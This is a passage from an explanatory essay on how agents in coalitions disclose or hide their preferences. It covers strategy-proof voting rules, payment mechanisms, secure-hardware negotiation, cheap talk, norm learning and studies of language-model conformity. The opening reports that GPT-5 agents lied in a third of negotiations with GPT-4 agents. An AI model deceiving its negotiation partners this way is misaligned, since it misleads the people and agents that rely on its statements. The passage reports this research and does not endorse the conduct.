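When GPT-5 and GPT-4 agents negotiated with each other, GPT-5 agents lied in 33.3 per cent of cases and GPT-4 agents never did. The researchers analysed these conversations by hand, and their reported percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so the sample may have been very small.

### What secrecy costs

An agent that keeps its desires private may miss out on trades, such as the newcomer's exchange of temperature for starting time.

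An agent that understates what a deal is worth to it can also lose the deal. Suppose two members each need a report that would take 6 hours to write alone. The reports overlap, so the members could write both with 8 hours of work in total. Each report is worth 5 hours of work to the member who needs it, so neither would write one alone. If both say so, they work 4 hours each and gain 1. If one claims that its report is worth only 3 hours, it works 3 hours and gains 2, while the other works 5 and gains nothing. If both claim 3, the reports appear to be worth 6 hours in total, less than the 8 they would take, so the members write neither.

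Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare two ways to handle such claims. Under a strict rule, the negotiation ends if both agents say that their goals are not worth pursuing alone. This discourages understatement, but here it would also stop two honest members from cooperating. Under a tolerant rule, the negotiation continues, which lets the honest members reach a deal but makes it tempting to claim 3 instead of 5.

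An agent that stays out of a group to protect private information can also end up worse off. In *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues object to forcing learning agents to share private information, partly because other agents could exploit it. They instead let agents choose whether to join a federation, and in their experiments the agents that stayed out did worse for themselves. Members shared what they had learned about how to act rather than what they wanted, so the result applies only loosely to desires.

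An agent that withholds information may also seem uncooperative and lose its partners' trust, as Juneja and colleagues point out. The essay *Lying in negotiations: a maximally bad problem* notes that people often bargain with the same partners repeatedly, and that those who exploit others' ignorance too much face scepticism or attacks on their reputation. A colleague who learns that the newcomer only pretended to want a late start may not believe it the next time it says a room is too warm.

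Finally, others may be able to work out an agent's desires from what it does. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars approaching a junction. Each driver can tell from the other car's lane where it is going, but not how long its driver is willing to wait. Similarly, colleagues who see the newcomer regularly taking off its jacket can tell that it wants a cooler room, but not what it would give up to get one.

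## Rules that make honest disclosure safe

The members who want the coolest and the warmest room exaggerate because the Room agent averages the reports. They would have no reason to exaggerate if it took the median, the middle report when the reports are ordered from lowest to highest. A rule is strategy-proof if no member can gain by misreporting its desires.

### The median rule

If the members honestly report 18, 21 and 23 degrees, the median is 21. The member who wants 21 already has its ideal temperature, so it can't gain by reporting anything else. For the newcomer, who wants 18, any report up to 21 leaves the median at 21, and a higher report makes the room warmer. For the member who wants 23, any report of 21 or more leaves the median unchanged, and a lower report makes the room cooler.

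A member that misreports its ideal can only leave the median where it is or push it further from that ideal. This is true whatever the others report, honestly or not, so the member doesn't need to guess what they will do.

The members' desires must be single-peaked, meaning each member has one best temperature and, of two temperatures on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. A member may still mind a room one degree too warm more than a room one degree too cold. Duncan Black introduced such preferences in 1948, according to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), and showed that the median also beats any other option in a majority vote. Here, 21 wins because two of the three members prefer it to anything cooler and two prefer it to anything warmer.

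*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) covers rules under which members have single-peaked preferences and report only their ideal outcomes. Suppose such a rule is strategy-proof, treats all members alike and never picks an outcome when another would suit some members better and none worse. Moulin showed that the rule must take the median of the members' reports and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than members.

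Fixed ballots let a coalition add a goal of its own. If the Room agent adds two ballots at 19 to save energy, the five numbers are 18, 19, 19, 21 and 23, and the room is set to 19. Members still cannot gain by lying. A fixed ballot also helps when the member who wants 23 is absent. The two remaining reports have no single middle number, and averaging them would give members a reason to exaggerate again. Adding a fixed ballot at 20 makes 20 the middle number.

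The median can reward lying when preferences have more than one peak. Suppose the newcomer likes 18 degrees in a jumper, would accept 23 in shirtsleeves, and hates 21 because it keeps putting the jumper on and taking it off. If reporting 18 makes the median 21 and reporting 23 makes it 23, the newcomer does better by reporting 23, even though it prefers 18.

The median also doesn't reflect how much members care. When only the newcomer and the colleague who wants 23 degrees were present, they could trade temperature for starting time and get 4 and 5. Taking a separate median for each issue, with fixed ballots at 20.5 degrees and 14:00, would keep both honest but give them only 3 each.

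A strategy-proof rule also doesn't protect against false members. If the newcomer registers two extra Personal Comfort agents that also report 18, three of the five reports are 18, so the median is 18. The badges at Villa Wega would make this difficult, but a coalition of programs may have no equivalent.

### The revelation principle

A coalition with a mediator it can trust can achieve as much by asking members what they want as it could with a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of bargaining. By the revelation principle, the mediator can match whatever a procedure achieves in equilibrium by using a rule that asks members for their desires and makes honesty an equilibrium.

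The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a short proof. In a given equilibrium of any procedure, an agent with desires t sends a message m(t). If a mediator instead asks each agent for its desires and sends the corresponding message on its behalf, an agent that falsely reports t′ gets the outcome of sending m(t′). The agent could have sent m(t′) itself in the original procedure and, in equilibrium, had nothing to gain by doing so, so it has nothing to gain by lying to the mediator.

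At Villa Wega, the mediator could exaggerate on the members' behalf. Given ideals of 18, 21 and 23, it would work out that the members would have reported 16, 21 and 26, and set the room to the average of those reports, 21. Each exaggerated report also depends on the other members' ideals, so the proof does not apply directly, but each member still does best by reporting their true ideal. With three members and a scale from 16 to 26, the mediator always chooses the median of the three ideals and two fixed ballots, at 19.33 and 22.67, which is one of Moulin's rules.

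The principle also makes it possible to prove that a goal is unachievable, because if no rule based on honest reports achieves it, no procedure does. However, honesty need not be the only equilibrium, and the others may be much worse for the members.

The mediator must also keep the reports confidential, a requirement Myerson (2007) makes explicit in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. And the coalition must stick to the rule after it has the reports. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study the case where whoever sets the rule can commit to it for one period but not for the next. The rule-setter can then use an honest report to decide what to demand later, as in the ratchet effect, so the agent may prefer to lie. For example, using the median makes it safe for the newcomer to report 18 when the group sets the temperature, but a colleague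 who sees the report can still propose a ban on fans.

Doval and Skreta address this by making what the rule-setter learns part of the design. The agent reports to a device, and the rule-setter sees only the decision and a limited message about the agent. The Room agent could similarly announce the temperature and delete the reports. The member who wants 23 could then infer that one colleague reported 21 and the other 21 or less, but could not tell that the newcomer reported 18. Boman's pronouncer could be such a device if its operator were bound to use the agents' values only for the advice.

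### Payments that reward honesty

When a decision depends on how much members care, payments can make it safe for them to disclose this. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed this in the early 1970s, when economists generally believed that people would always understate what a shared good was worth to them. In the simplest version of the Clarke mechanism, each member reports what a project is worth to it, and the group goes ahead if the total exceeds the cost. Each member then pays the cost minus the total that the others reported.

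Suppose the meeting group can buy a cooling unit for the summer for 90 euros.

| Member | Value of the unit (€) | Total the others report (€) | Payment (€) | Gain (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 60 | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| Member who wants 21 degrees | 25 | 80 | 10 | 15 |
| Member who wants 23 degrees | 20 | 85 | 5 | 15 |

The total is 105 euros, so the group buys the unit. The newcomer's report affects whether the group buys, but not what the newcomer pays. With any report above 45, the newcomer gets the unit for 45 euros, and with a lower one it misses a gain of 15 euros. If the unit were worth only 40 to the newcomer, an honest report would stop the purchase. If it claimed 60 instead, it would pay 45 euros for something worth 40 to it.

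In general, a member's gain from the purchase is its own value plus the others' reported total, minus the cost. This is positive exactly when an honest report would make the group buy.

The payments total 60 euros, which leaves a shortfall of 30. If the members split the shortfall equally, the newcomer pays 55 euros in all. But if the newcomer reports 46 instead of 60, the group still buys, the shortfall drops to 2 euros and the newcomer pays 45.67. Splitting the shortfall therefore gives the newcomer a reason to lie again, so the money must come from outside the group, perhaps from the laboratory.

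Two members can also cheat together. If the two who value the unit at 25 and 20 both claim 45, the formula sets each payment at −15, so each member receives 15 euros as well as the unit. The mechanism also assumes that how much a member would pay does not depend on how much money it has, which is doubtful when the sums are large.

Later economists balanced the budget by requiring only that honesty be best on average, given what each member believes about the others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that some members would then rather not take part, which matters for a coalition whose members can leave. If everyone must agree to a project, the chance of funding it can fall towards zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests this is one reason French villages, which required unanimity, were slower than English ones to drain marshes and enclose fields.

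### What no rule can achieve

The median rule relies on single-peaked preferences and the Clarke mechanism on payments. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers groups that have neither. If such a group chooses among at least three possible outcomes and members may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one member always gets its favourite.

For example, suppose two members vote to meet in the small room, two vote for the library, and a tie goes to the small room. The newcomer likes the canteen best, then the library, then the small room. If it votes honestly for the canteen, the tie stands and it gets its last choice, so it does better by voting for the library, its second choice. The theorem implies that changing the voting system can move this problem to other situations but can't eliminate it.

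A lie may not often help the newcomer, who has to know roughly how the others will vote to find one that does. Honest disclosure is safe in a majority vote between two options. Restricting preferences can also help. *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* explains that this may remove the cases in which a lie would have helped.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a sale between two agents who each know only their own value for the object. Suppose a colleague has the window seat and the newcomer offers to buy it. With Myerson's numbers, the seat is worth either 0 or 80 euros to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. A sale can benefit both unless the seat is worth 80 to the seller and 20 to the buyer.

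Suppose a mediator recommends a sale whenever the buyer's value is higher than the value the seller reports, at a price halfway between the two. A colleague values the seat at 0 euros, and the buyer is equally likely to value it at 20 or 100. If the colleague is honest, it sells for 10 or 50 euros and receives 30 on average. If it claims 80, it sells only half the time, but at 90 euros, so it receives 45 on average.

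The mediator can remove the temptation to lie by sometimes refusing a sale. When the reported values are 0 and 20, it allows the sale five times in six, at 20 euros. When they are 80 and 100, it allows the sale equally often, at 80 euros. When they are 0 and 100, it always allows the sale, at 50 euros. The colleague with a value of 0 then expects to gain 33.33 euros whether or not it lies. But one time in twelve, this rule blocks a sale that would have benefited both colleagues.

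The general theorem assumes that the ranges of possible values overlap, that nobody has to trade and that nobody outside adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure can make the sale happen exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, even the best procedure completes the sale only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher, which loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

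### Saying whom one wants to work with

Sometimes an agent's desires are about its partners. In *Researching with Whom?*, Alcalde and Revilla (2003) look for a strategy-proof way to divide researchers into teams when each cares only about who is in their own team. They also want the division to be stable, meaning that no group of researchers would all prefer to form their own team.

Tops responsiveness is an assumption about how researchers rank teams. From any set of colleagues, a researcher can pick out one favourite group of partners. The researcher judges a team by the favourite group it contains and, if two teams contain the same one, prefers the team without the extra people.

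Under this rule, each researcher names its favourite partners. For each researcher, the rule collects those partners, then their favourites, and so on until nobody new appears. If following these choices from any member of the resulting set reaches every other member, the set becomes a team. The rule then repeats with the remaining researchers.

In one of their examples, with names added here, Ana most wants to work with Ben, Ben with Eva, and Eva with Ana. The rule puts all three in one team. Pairing Ben with Eva and leaving Ana alone would also be stable, but Eva likes that less than the team of three. If a rule chose that division, Eva could pretend that she would rather work alone than with only Ben, and the team of three would then be the only stable division.

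Alcalde and Revilla prove that, under tops responsiveness, their rule is the only one that is both stable and strategy-proof. But this assumption rules out a common type of desire, that of an agent that would rather work alone than share its favourite partner with someone it dislikes.

Rodriguez-Alvarez (2004), in *On the Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Coalition Formation Rules*, assumes instead that an agent's view of a colleague does not depend on who else is in the group. If it would rather pair up with that colleague than be alone, it welcomes the colleague into any group. With three or more agents, no rule can then meet all four of these requirements:

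- No agent can gain by lying.
- No agent ends up worse off than it would be alone.
- An agent cannot change other agents' groups by changing its report unless its own group changes too.
- Every way of dividing up the agents is possible for some set of desires.

Any three of these requirements are compatible. For example, a rule could put everyone in one coalition if all prefer that to being alone, and otherwise leave everyone alone. This rule meets the first three requirements but can never produce a pair. A coalition that lets members leave can hardly give up the second requirement, so the practical choice is often to limit which groups may form. *Strategy-proof coalition formation* (2005) reaches a similar result with a condition called flexibility in place of the fourth requirement. The rules that remain severely restrict the possible groups, in a way that fits hierarchical organisations.

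### Computing on encrypted reports

Even under a strategy-proof rule, the newcomer has to trust whoever collects the reports. Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. One method, secret sharing, splits each report into parts that reveal nothing on their own. In the table, each member splits its temperature into three random-looking numbers whose sum, ignoring the hundreds, equals the temperature. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other two members.

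| Report | Part for the newcomer | Part for the member who wants 21 | Part for the member who wants 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 71 | 64 | 83 |
| 21 | 35 | 90 | 96 |
| 23 | 40 | 58 | 25 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 46 | 12 | 4 |

The members announce only the totals in the last row. These add up to 62, which gives the correct average of 20.67, and nobody has seen another member's report. But if the other two members tell each other what they reported, they can subtract 21 and 23 from 62 and find the newcomer's 18. Better encryption would not prevent this, because people can sometimes work out the inputs to a calculation from its result.

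Encryption does not make members honest either. They can still pull an encrypted average toward what they want by exaggerating, and nobody can see who claimed to want 26 degrees. The group should therefore compute a median, which is slower because it requires comparing hidden numbers as well as adding them.

Under some rules, reports need to stay secret only until everyone has submitted one. If the colleague selling the seat learned that the newcomer had reported 100, it could claim 80 and get 66.67 euros on average instead of 50. A commitment scheme prevents members from basing their reports on what others have reported. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes how the sender first sends a string that fixes its message without revealing it, then later reveals the message and proves it is the original. Everyone still sees the reports in the end.

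AI agents often state their users' desires in words, which are harder to compute on than structured data. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that cryptographic methods offer provable security but can reduce performance. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) points out that the standard methods suit structured data and that running a generative model under encryption takes a lot of computation. It proposes running the model inside secure hardware so that the model can work on several parties' private texts.

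Such hardware shields a program and its data even from the machine's owner, and outsiders can check which program is running. Computing this way is much faster than computing on encrypted data, but the members have to trust the manufacturer. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists attacks that have extracted secrets from timing and patterns of memory use.

*AgentCrypt* (2025) deals with agents that pass messages along a chain. If an agent requests a credit score through three others, encryption lets those three relay the score without reading it. The requesting agent still learns the score and can misuse it.

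### Disclosure on condition

An agent can also make its disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates why this might be necessary with an example of two countries disputing territory. One could avoid war by proving that its army is strong. But the inspectors who confirmed this would also discover the army's weak point, which the other country could then attack. The strong country therefore refuses inspection, and the two go to war.

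In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each player instead submits a device that reads the other players' devices before it discloses anything or acts. The strong country's device admits the inspectors only if the other country's device commits to a peaceful division and to not attacking. Otherwise, the strong country reveals nothing and punishes the other country. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with such devices can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. These include efficient outcomes that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would otherwise rule out.

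This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model assumes that a player can withhold information but cannot fake it. That assumption is plausible for an army that inspectors can count, but less plausible for desires. A program might prove its desires by showing the relevant part of its code, but a person can't prove that a cool room is worth 4 to them.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that could serve as devices. Each program simulates the others to check whether they would disclose and cooperate, and does the same if they would. Each also cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, so that the programs don't simulate one another forever. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game if the probability is 1 per cent.

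A more serious weakness is that a program's code may contain the secret it should protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read one another's code, and deleting everything if a copy tries to take out information that another agent has refused to disclose.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea for an inventor who has to describe an invention to sell it but fears that the investor will take it without paying. Both sides send AI agents into secure hardware, where the inventor's agent can disclose everything. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment, and otherwise it deletes the conversation.

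Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. With no protection, the inventor stays silent and gets 40. If the agents negotiate inside the hardware, they split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. The protection holds only up to a certain value, because if the invention is worth enough, the hardware providers would gain by breaking in together, even at the risk of a penalty. The investor has the invention after a deal, so the method protects an agent when negotiations fail but not when a partner later misuses what it bought.

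The agents must also recognise when they are safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten language models in the role of the inventor's agent, using ten inventions and 2,000 runs in total. They varied what the agent learned about its surroundings, and another model scored its reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
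|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| It is in secure hardware | 0.445 |
| It is in secure hardware, and a check confirms this | 0.468 |
| It is in secure hardware, but the check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed, but they differed widely when it succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71 per cent. Newer models may respond differently.

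Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. However, their agents were not running in secure hardware, and the result of the check was made up. An agent that sees only a line of text reporting success has some reason to stay cautious, since whoever controls its inputs could have written that line.

In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park expected language-model players to form more alliances if failed negotiations stayed secret. The players instead sent fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances. The researchers suspect that the players did not recognise that secrecy protected them, but the trial did not test this explanation.

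## Revising assessments after joining

A member that keeps its desires private, or discloses them and gets nothing in return, can still do better by improving its own estimates. After joining, it can revise:

- its beliefs about the world, such as whether tomorrow will be cold
- its beliefs about partners and norms, such as how often colleagues comment on drafts
- the values it places on outcomes, such as how much a cool room matters to it.

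Later events can show whether an agent was right to change the probabilities in its expected utility calculation, as it does when its beliefs change, but they can't show that the utilities it adopts with new values are wrong. This is why people disagree about whether an agent that comes to want something else has learned, compromised or lost sight of its own aims.

### A forecast from another member

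The Room agent in the earlier example had four possible acts, but the norms of two coalitions left it only two: bringing in corridor air and doing nothing. Bringing in corridor air has a utility of 0.50 in any weather. Doing nothing has a utility of 0.75 if the weather is mild and 0 if it is cold. The agent puts the probability of mild weather at 0.4, which gives doing nothing an expected utility of 0.30, so it brings in corridor air.

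Suppose another member knows tomorrow's weather and always tells the truth. The agent can then do nothing on mild days and bring in corridor air on cold ones, which gives it 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60. The forecast is worth 0.10 to the agent, although the norms have not changed.

But the other member may have an office on the corridor and want to keep the warm air there. Suppose it tells the truth with probability q and otherwise says "mild" whatever the weather. A forecast of "cold" is then always true, but the agent would have brought in corridor air anyway, so only a forecast of "mild" can change what it does.

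The agent hears "mild" on every mild day and on those cold days when the member lies. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known,

P(mild | "mild") = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6(1 − q)) = 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.6q)

Doing nothing after hearing "mild" is worth 0.75 times this probability. It is at least as good as corridor air if

0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.6q) ≥ 0.50

This simplifies to 0.30q ≥ 0.20, or q ≥ 2/3.

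An agent that acts on the forecasts gets 0.30 + 0.30q over all days. That is 0.57 if q is 0.9, but only 0.45 if q is 0.5, which is less than it would get by ignoring the forecasts. The threshold for q also depends on the climate, and would be only 0.5 if half of all days were mild.

The agent can estimate q by comparing the member's past forecasts with the weather on cold days. Correct forecasts on mild days are no evidence of honesty, because the member always says "mild" on those days. If the member said "cold" on nine of the last twelve cold days, the agent might put q at 0.75 and act on the next forecast. But twelve days is a small sample, and a strategic member could build up a good record and then lie on the day it cares about most.

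### Combining vague assessments

The agent usually can't give q a single value. If it knows only that q is between 0.6 and 0.8, acting on the forecasts is worth between 0.48 and 0.54, so it can't tell whether this is better than 0.50. But a range is sometimes enough to decide. If the agent has no forecast and puts the probability of mild weather between 0.3 and 0.5, doing nothing is worth at most 0.375, so corridor air is better across the whole range.

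In 1996, Love Ekenberg, Mats Danielson and Magnus Boman studied how to combine such vague assessments from several agents, taking into account each agent's credibility. One simple way is to weight each agent's interval by the agent's credibility, which can itself be an interval.

Suppose one colleague puts the probability of mild weather between 0.3 and 0.5, and another between 0.6 and 0.9. The Room agent gives the first colleague a weight between 0.5 and 0.7 and gives the second the remainder. The lowest combined probability is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39, and the highest is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. Doing nothing is therefore worth between 0.29 and 0.53, and the agent still can't be sure that corridor air is better.

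The calculation shows that the agent should next find out whether the first colleague deserves a weight of at least 0.6. If so, doing nothing would be worth less than 0.50 throughout, and the agent could stop there. A cautious agent that can't find out would compare the worst cases and choose corridor air.

Weighting goes wrong if the sources are not independent. If both colleagues read the same weather report, the agent has only one source.

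### Why interested members give coarse advice

The forecaster on the corridor lies with a fixed probability, but a strategic member chooses each message for its effect on the listener. A strategic listener allows for this. Economists call such messages cheap talk when they don't in themselves lower the sender's payoff, don't commit anyone to anything and can't be verified.

Suppose the right heating time for tomorrow is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120 minutes, and only one colleague knows it. The Room agent wants to heat for exactly that long. The colleague gets cold easily and wants 12 minutes more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between how long the heating runs and how long they want it to run.

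If the agent believed exact figures, the colleague would add 12 minutes to each. If the agent then subtracted 12, the colleague would add 24. Exact reports therefore can't last, but the colleague can still give a vaguer one. Suppose it says only whether the right time is below or above 36 minutes, and the agent heats for 18 or 78 minutes, the middle of each range. When the right time is exactly 36, the colleague wants 48, which is 30 minutes from both. When the right time is lower, the colleague prefers 18, and when it is higher, 78, so it has no reason to lie.

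Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that equilibrium communication always takes this form, in which the sender in effect reports only a range. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands. Under further assumptions, the listener does better when the two sides' interests are closer. If the colleague wanted only 3 extra minutes, it could credibly distinguish four ranges, divided at 12, 36 and 72 minutes, but if it wanted 30 or more, it could convey nothing.

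These are the most informative equilibria. There is always another in which the agent ignores the colleague, who then has no reason to say anything useful. Checking the colleague's advice may not help the agent. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that a sender may reveal less when the listener has information of its own. If the Room agent gets an outdoor thermometer, the colleague may therefore tell it less.

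Limits on what members can do may also make them less truthful. Venkatesh (2019), in *Communication and Commitment with Constraints in International Alliances*, models two allies contributing to a joint task when only one knows how much the task requires. In one example, the requirement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the informed ally wants 0.4 more than is required. If it can contribute as much as it likes, it tells the truth, because it can supply the extra itself by contributing 0.8 more than the requirement. If it can contribute at most 1, it tells the truth only up to a requirement of 0.2. Above that, it would exaggerate to get more from its partner, so the partner learns only that the requirement is higher than 0.2. With a limit below 0.8, the informed ally can't credibly reveal anything.

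Venkatesh has in mind limits set by budgets and troop numbers, but a norm could also impose one. A colleague with a small heater under the desk has little reason to overstate how cold the room will be. If the group bans private heaters, the colleague can get more warmth only through the Room agent, and forecasts of the room's temperature become less reliable. Venkatesh finds that both allies do better on average if the uninformed one commits in advance to how it will respond to each message.

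### Learning what partners can do

Working together also gives agents evidence about their partners that is harder to fake than a message. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation Under Uncertainty* (2004), Chalkiadakis and Boutilier proposed a model in which agents form coalitions repeatedly and learn about one another's abilities from the results. A longer version, *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (2010), gives the example of a skilled carpenter who needs an electrician for a building project. An ambitious project pays 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

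| Electrician's skill | Carpenter's belief at first | Chance of success | Belief after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Bad | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.39 |

At first, the project is worth 540 on average. If it fails, the carpenter multiplies the probability of each skill level by the chance of failure at that level, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Another ambitious project with this electrician is then worth only about 370 on average. A project with a second electrician, whom the carpenter rates good, medium or bad with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, is worth 430. The carpenter should switch after one failure, even though a good electrician would fail one time in five.

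With the same numbers, knowing the first electrician's skill in advance would be worth 75. The carpenter would hire this electrician only if they were good, yielding 800, and would otherwise hire the second, yielding 430. That averages 615, compared with 540 without the information. As with the weather forecast, the whole gain comes from cases where the information changes the choice.

An agent may join a partner it knows little about, even at a short-term loss, because it can keep working with one who turns out to be good. The partner must also agree. An agent learns only from its own coalition's results, so two members with different histories can disagree about what a third can do.

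In this model, agents learn nothing from what partners say during negotiations. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier note that agents usually have a reason to exaggerate their abilities, so they have agents learn from results instead, which partners in the model cannot manipulate. Real partners sometimes can, as when the newcomer writes only four comments a month to avoid a higher quota and so seems less capable than it is.

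### Inferring the coalition's norms

Newcomers must also work out unwritten rules. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) have a learning agent assume that the others all follow the same norms while pursuing their own desires. If an agent passes up something it would be expected to want, the learner considers it more likely that a norm forbids taking it.

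The researchers tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river that gradually gets polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. The learner watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. A norm counted as learned once its probability reached 0.95. On average, the learner picked up 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it learned were real, which works out to roughly four real norms and nine false ones.

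Some of the false norms were looser versions of real ones and do little harm. Others applied to situations that never arose. For example, the learner concluded that it must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, but the river never got that dirty because others kept cleaning it. When the group had only one norm, just 6 per cent of the norms the learner picked up were real, so a newcomer to a permissive coalition may restrict itself for no reason.

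The learner also made the opposite mistake. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples but had to chase them to do it, and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm a probability of only 0.4 because it took the failures as evidence against the rule.

At Villa Wega, a newcomer that arrives in January and never sees anyone open a window may infer that opening one is banned, when its colleagues keep them shut only because they are cold. The false norm then filters the newcomer's actions just as a real one would. Asking a colleague would settle the matter, but would also reveal that the newcomer wants the window open.

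Agents can even create norms this way. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no initial norms. The learners tried out possible rules, took one another's behaviour as evidence and settled on a shared set. Many of these norms served no purpose. The designers had made the agents want to comply with any norm they believed in, which helps to explain why useless ones survived.

### Language-model agents under group pressure

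An agent that learns from what others do and say can also abandon a correct belief. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in 1951 that people often give up a correct judgement when a unanimous group contradicts them. Zhu et al. and Weng et al. found in 2025 that language models do the same.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured the effect in 23 models with downloadable weights. Each model first answered alone, then again after the researchers told it what other models had supposedly said. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that models changed to the wrong answer attributed to the others.

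| What the other models said | General knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Most gave a wrong answer, one the correct answer | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| The same, expressed with certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

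Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which it is reasonable for a model to abandon. The researchers therefore looked separately at answers that models had kept when a single peer contradicted them. When four peers did so, models still gave up 14.7 per cent of these answers in general knowledge and 34.4 per cent in science. Models with more knowledge of a subject were more resistant, but larger models were not.

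The 23 models are smaller than the leading systems, with at most 70 billion parameters. But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour in six frontier models that chose between pairs of words. In the type of question with the largest effect, their choices shifted towards the group's by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. The models hardly changed their choices when the group's choice was far-fetched.

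An agent that changes its answer because others disagree sometimes corrects a mistake. Among the changes that *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) attributes to conformity in debates between agents, 349 turned a wrong answer into a correct one, 295 did the reverse and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In a separate test, accuracy was 5.6 per cent when none of four peers was right, 14.0 per cent with one, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. The agents mostly adopted whichever answer had more support, which works well only if most of the group is right.

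Hussain and Nielbo therefore also measured how often models accepted a correct answer from their peers after getting a question wrong. Instructions that made models more resistant to wrong peers also made them less open to correct ones. The strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, saved 7.9 percentage points of correct answers in general knowledge but lost 15.3 points of useful corrections. The Room agent faces the same trade-off if it ignores all forecasts, since it is protected from lies but loses 0.10 when the forecaster is honest.

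Reasoning step by step before answering was the only method that helped models both keep correct answers and accept corrections, and it did so only on general-knowledge subjects where they could usually derive the answer themselves. On those subjects, models kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. On hard science and factual recall, reasoning involved the same trade-off between the two as the other methods. An agent that can work out an answer has evidence to weigh against the group's opinion, but one that only remembers a fact has little to check it with.

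Models also respond to features of the group that have no bearing on who is right. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 models, each facing seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, models adopted that answer 13.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 16.7 per cent when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. Even the meaningless labels "Blue" and "Green" cut conformity to the other group to 4.2 per cent. When one peer from outside the group gave the correct answer, models followed their own group's wrong answer more often, 21.4 per cent of the time. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

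According to *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), repeating a single assertion can sway a model about as much as a real majority. Models that switched from a correct answer to a wrong one gave the wrong one an average probability of 0.92. A coalition therefore can't rely on a member's confidence to tell whether the member has good evidence or has given in.

In the experiments with scripted peers, models could not question their peers or check their record, but agents that can argue back don't necessarily do better. *SLMJury* (2026) describes debates among three small language models that judged whether answers were correct. When the models disagreed at first, peers talked the correct model out of its verdict in 35 to 40 per cent of cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 87.8 per cent for a single model to 87.0 per cent after debate, partly because models that agreed at the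 start did not debate.

### Changing what outcomes are worth

Researchers can count these errors because the questions have correct answers, but they have no correct answers to compare against when a group changes what an agent wants.

Suppose that after a year the newcomer seems to value a cool room at 1 instead of 4. It may have found 21 degrees comfortable. It may also be compromising, still wanting 18 degrees but no longer asking because it values the group. Or its colleagues' disapproval may have weakened the desire until it stopped pursuing something it would have been right to want.

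*Coalition Formation* treats compromise as rational. Its agents start from their preferred arrangements and make gradual concessions, which the paper describes as moving their preferences closer to those of the other agents. No agent has to accept an arrangement worse than its reference state, what it has if the talks fail.

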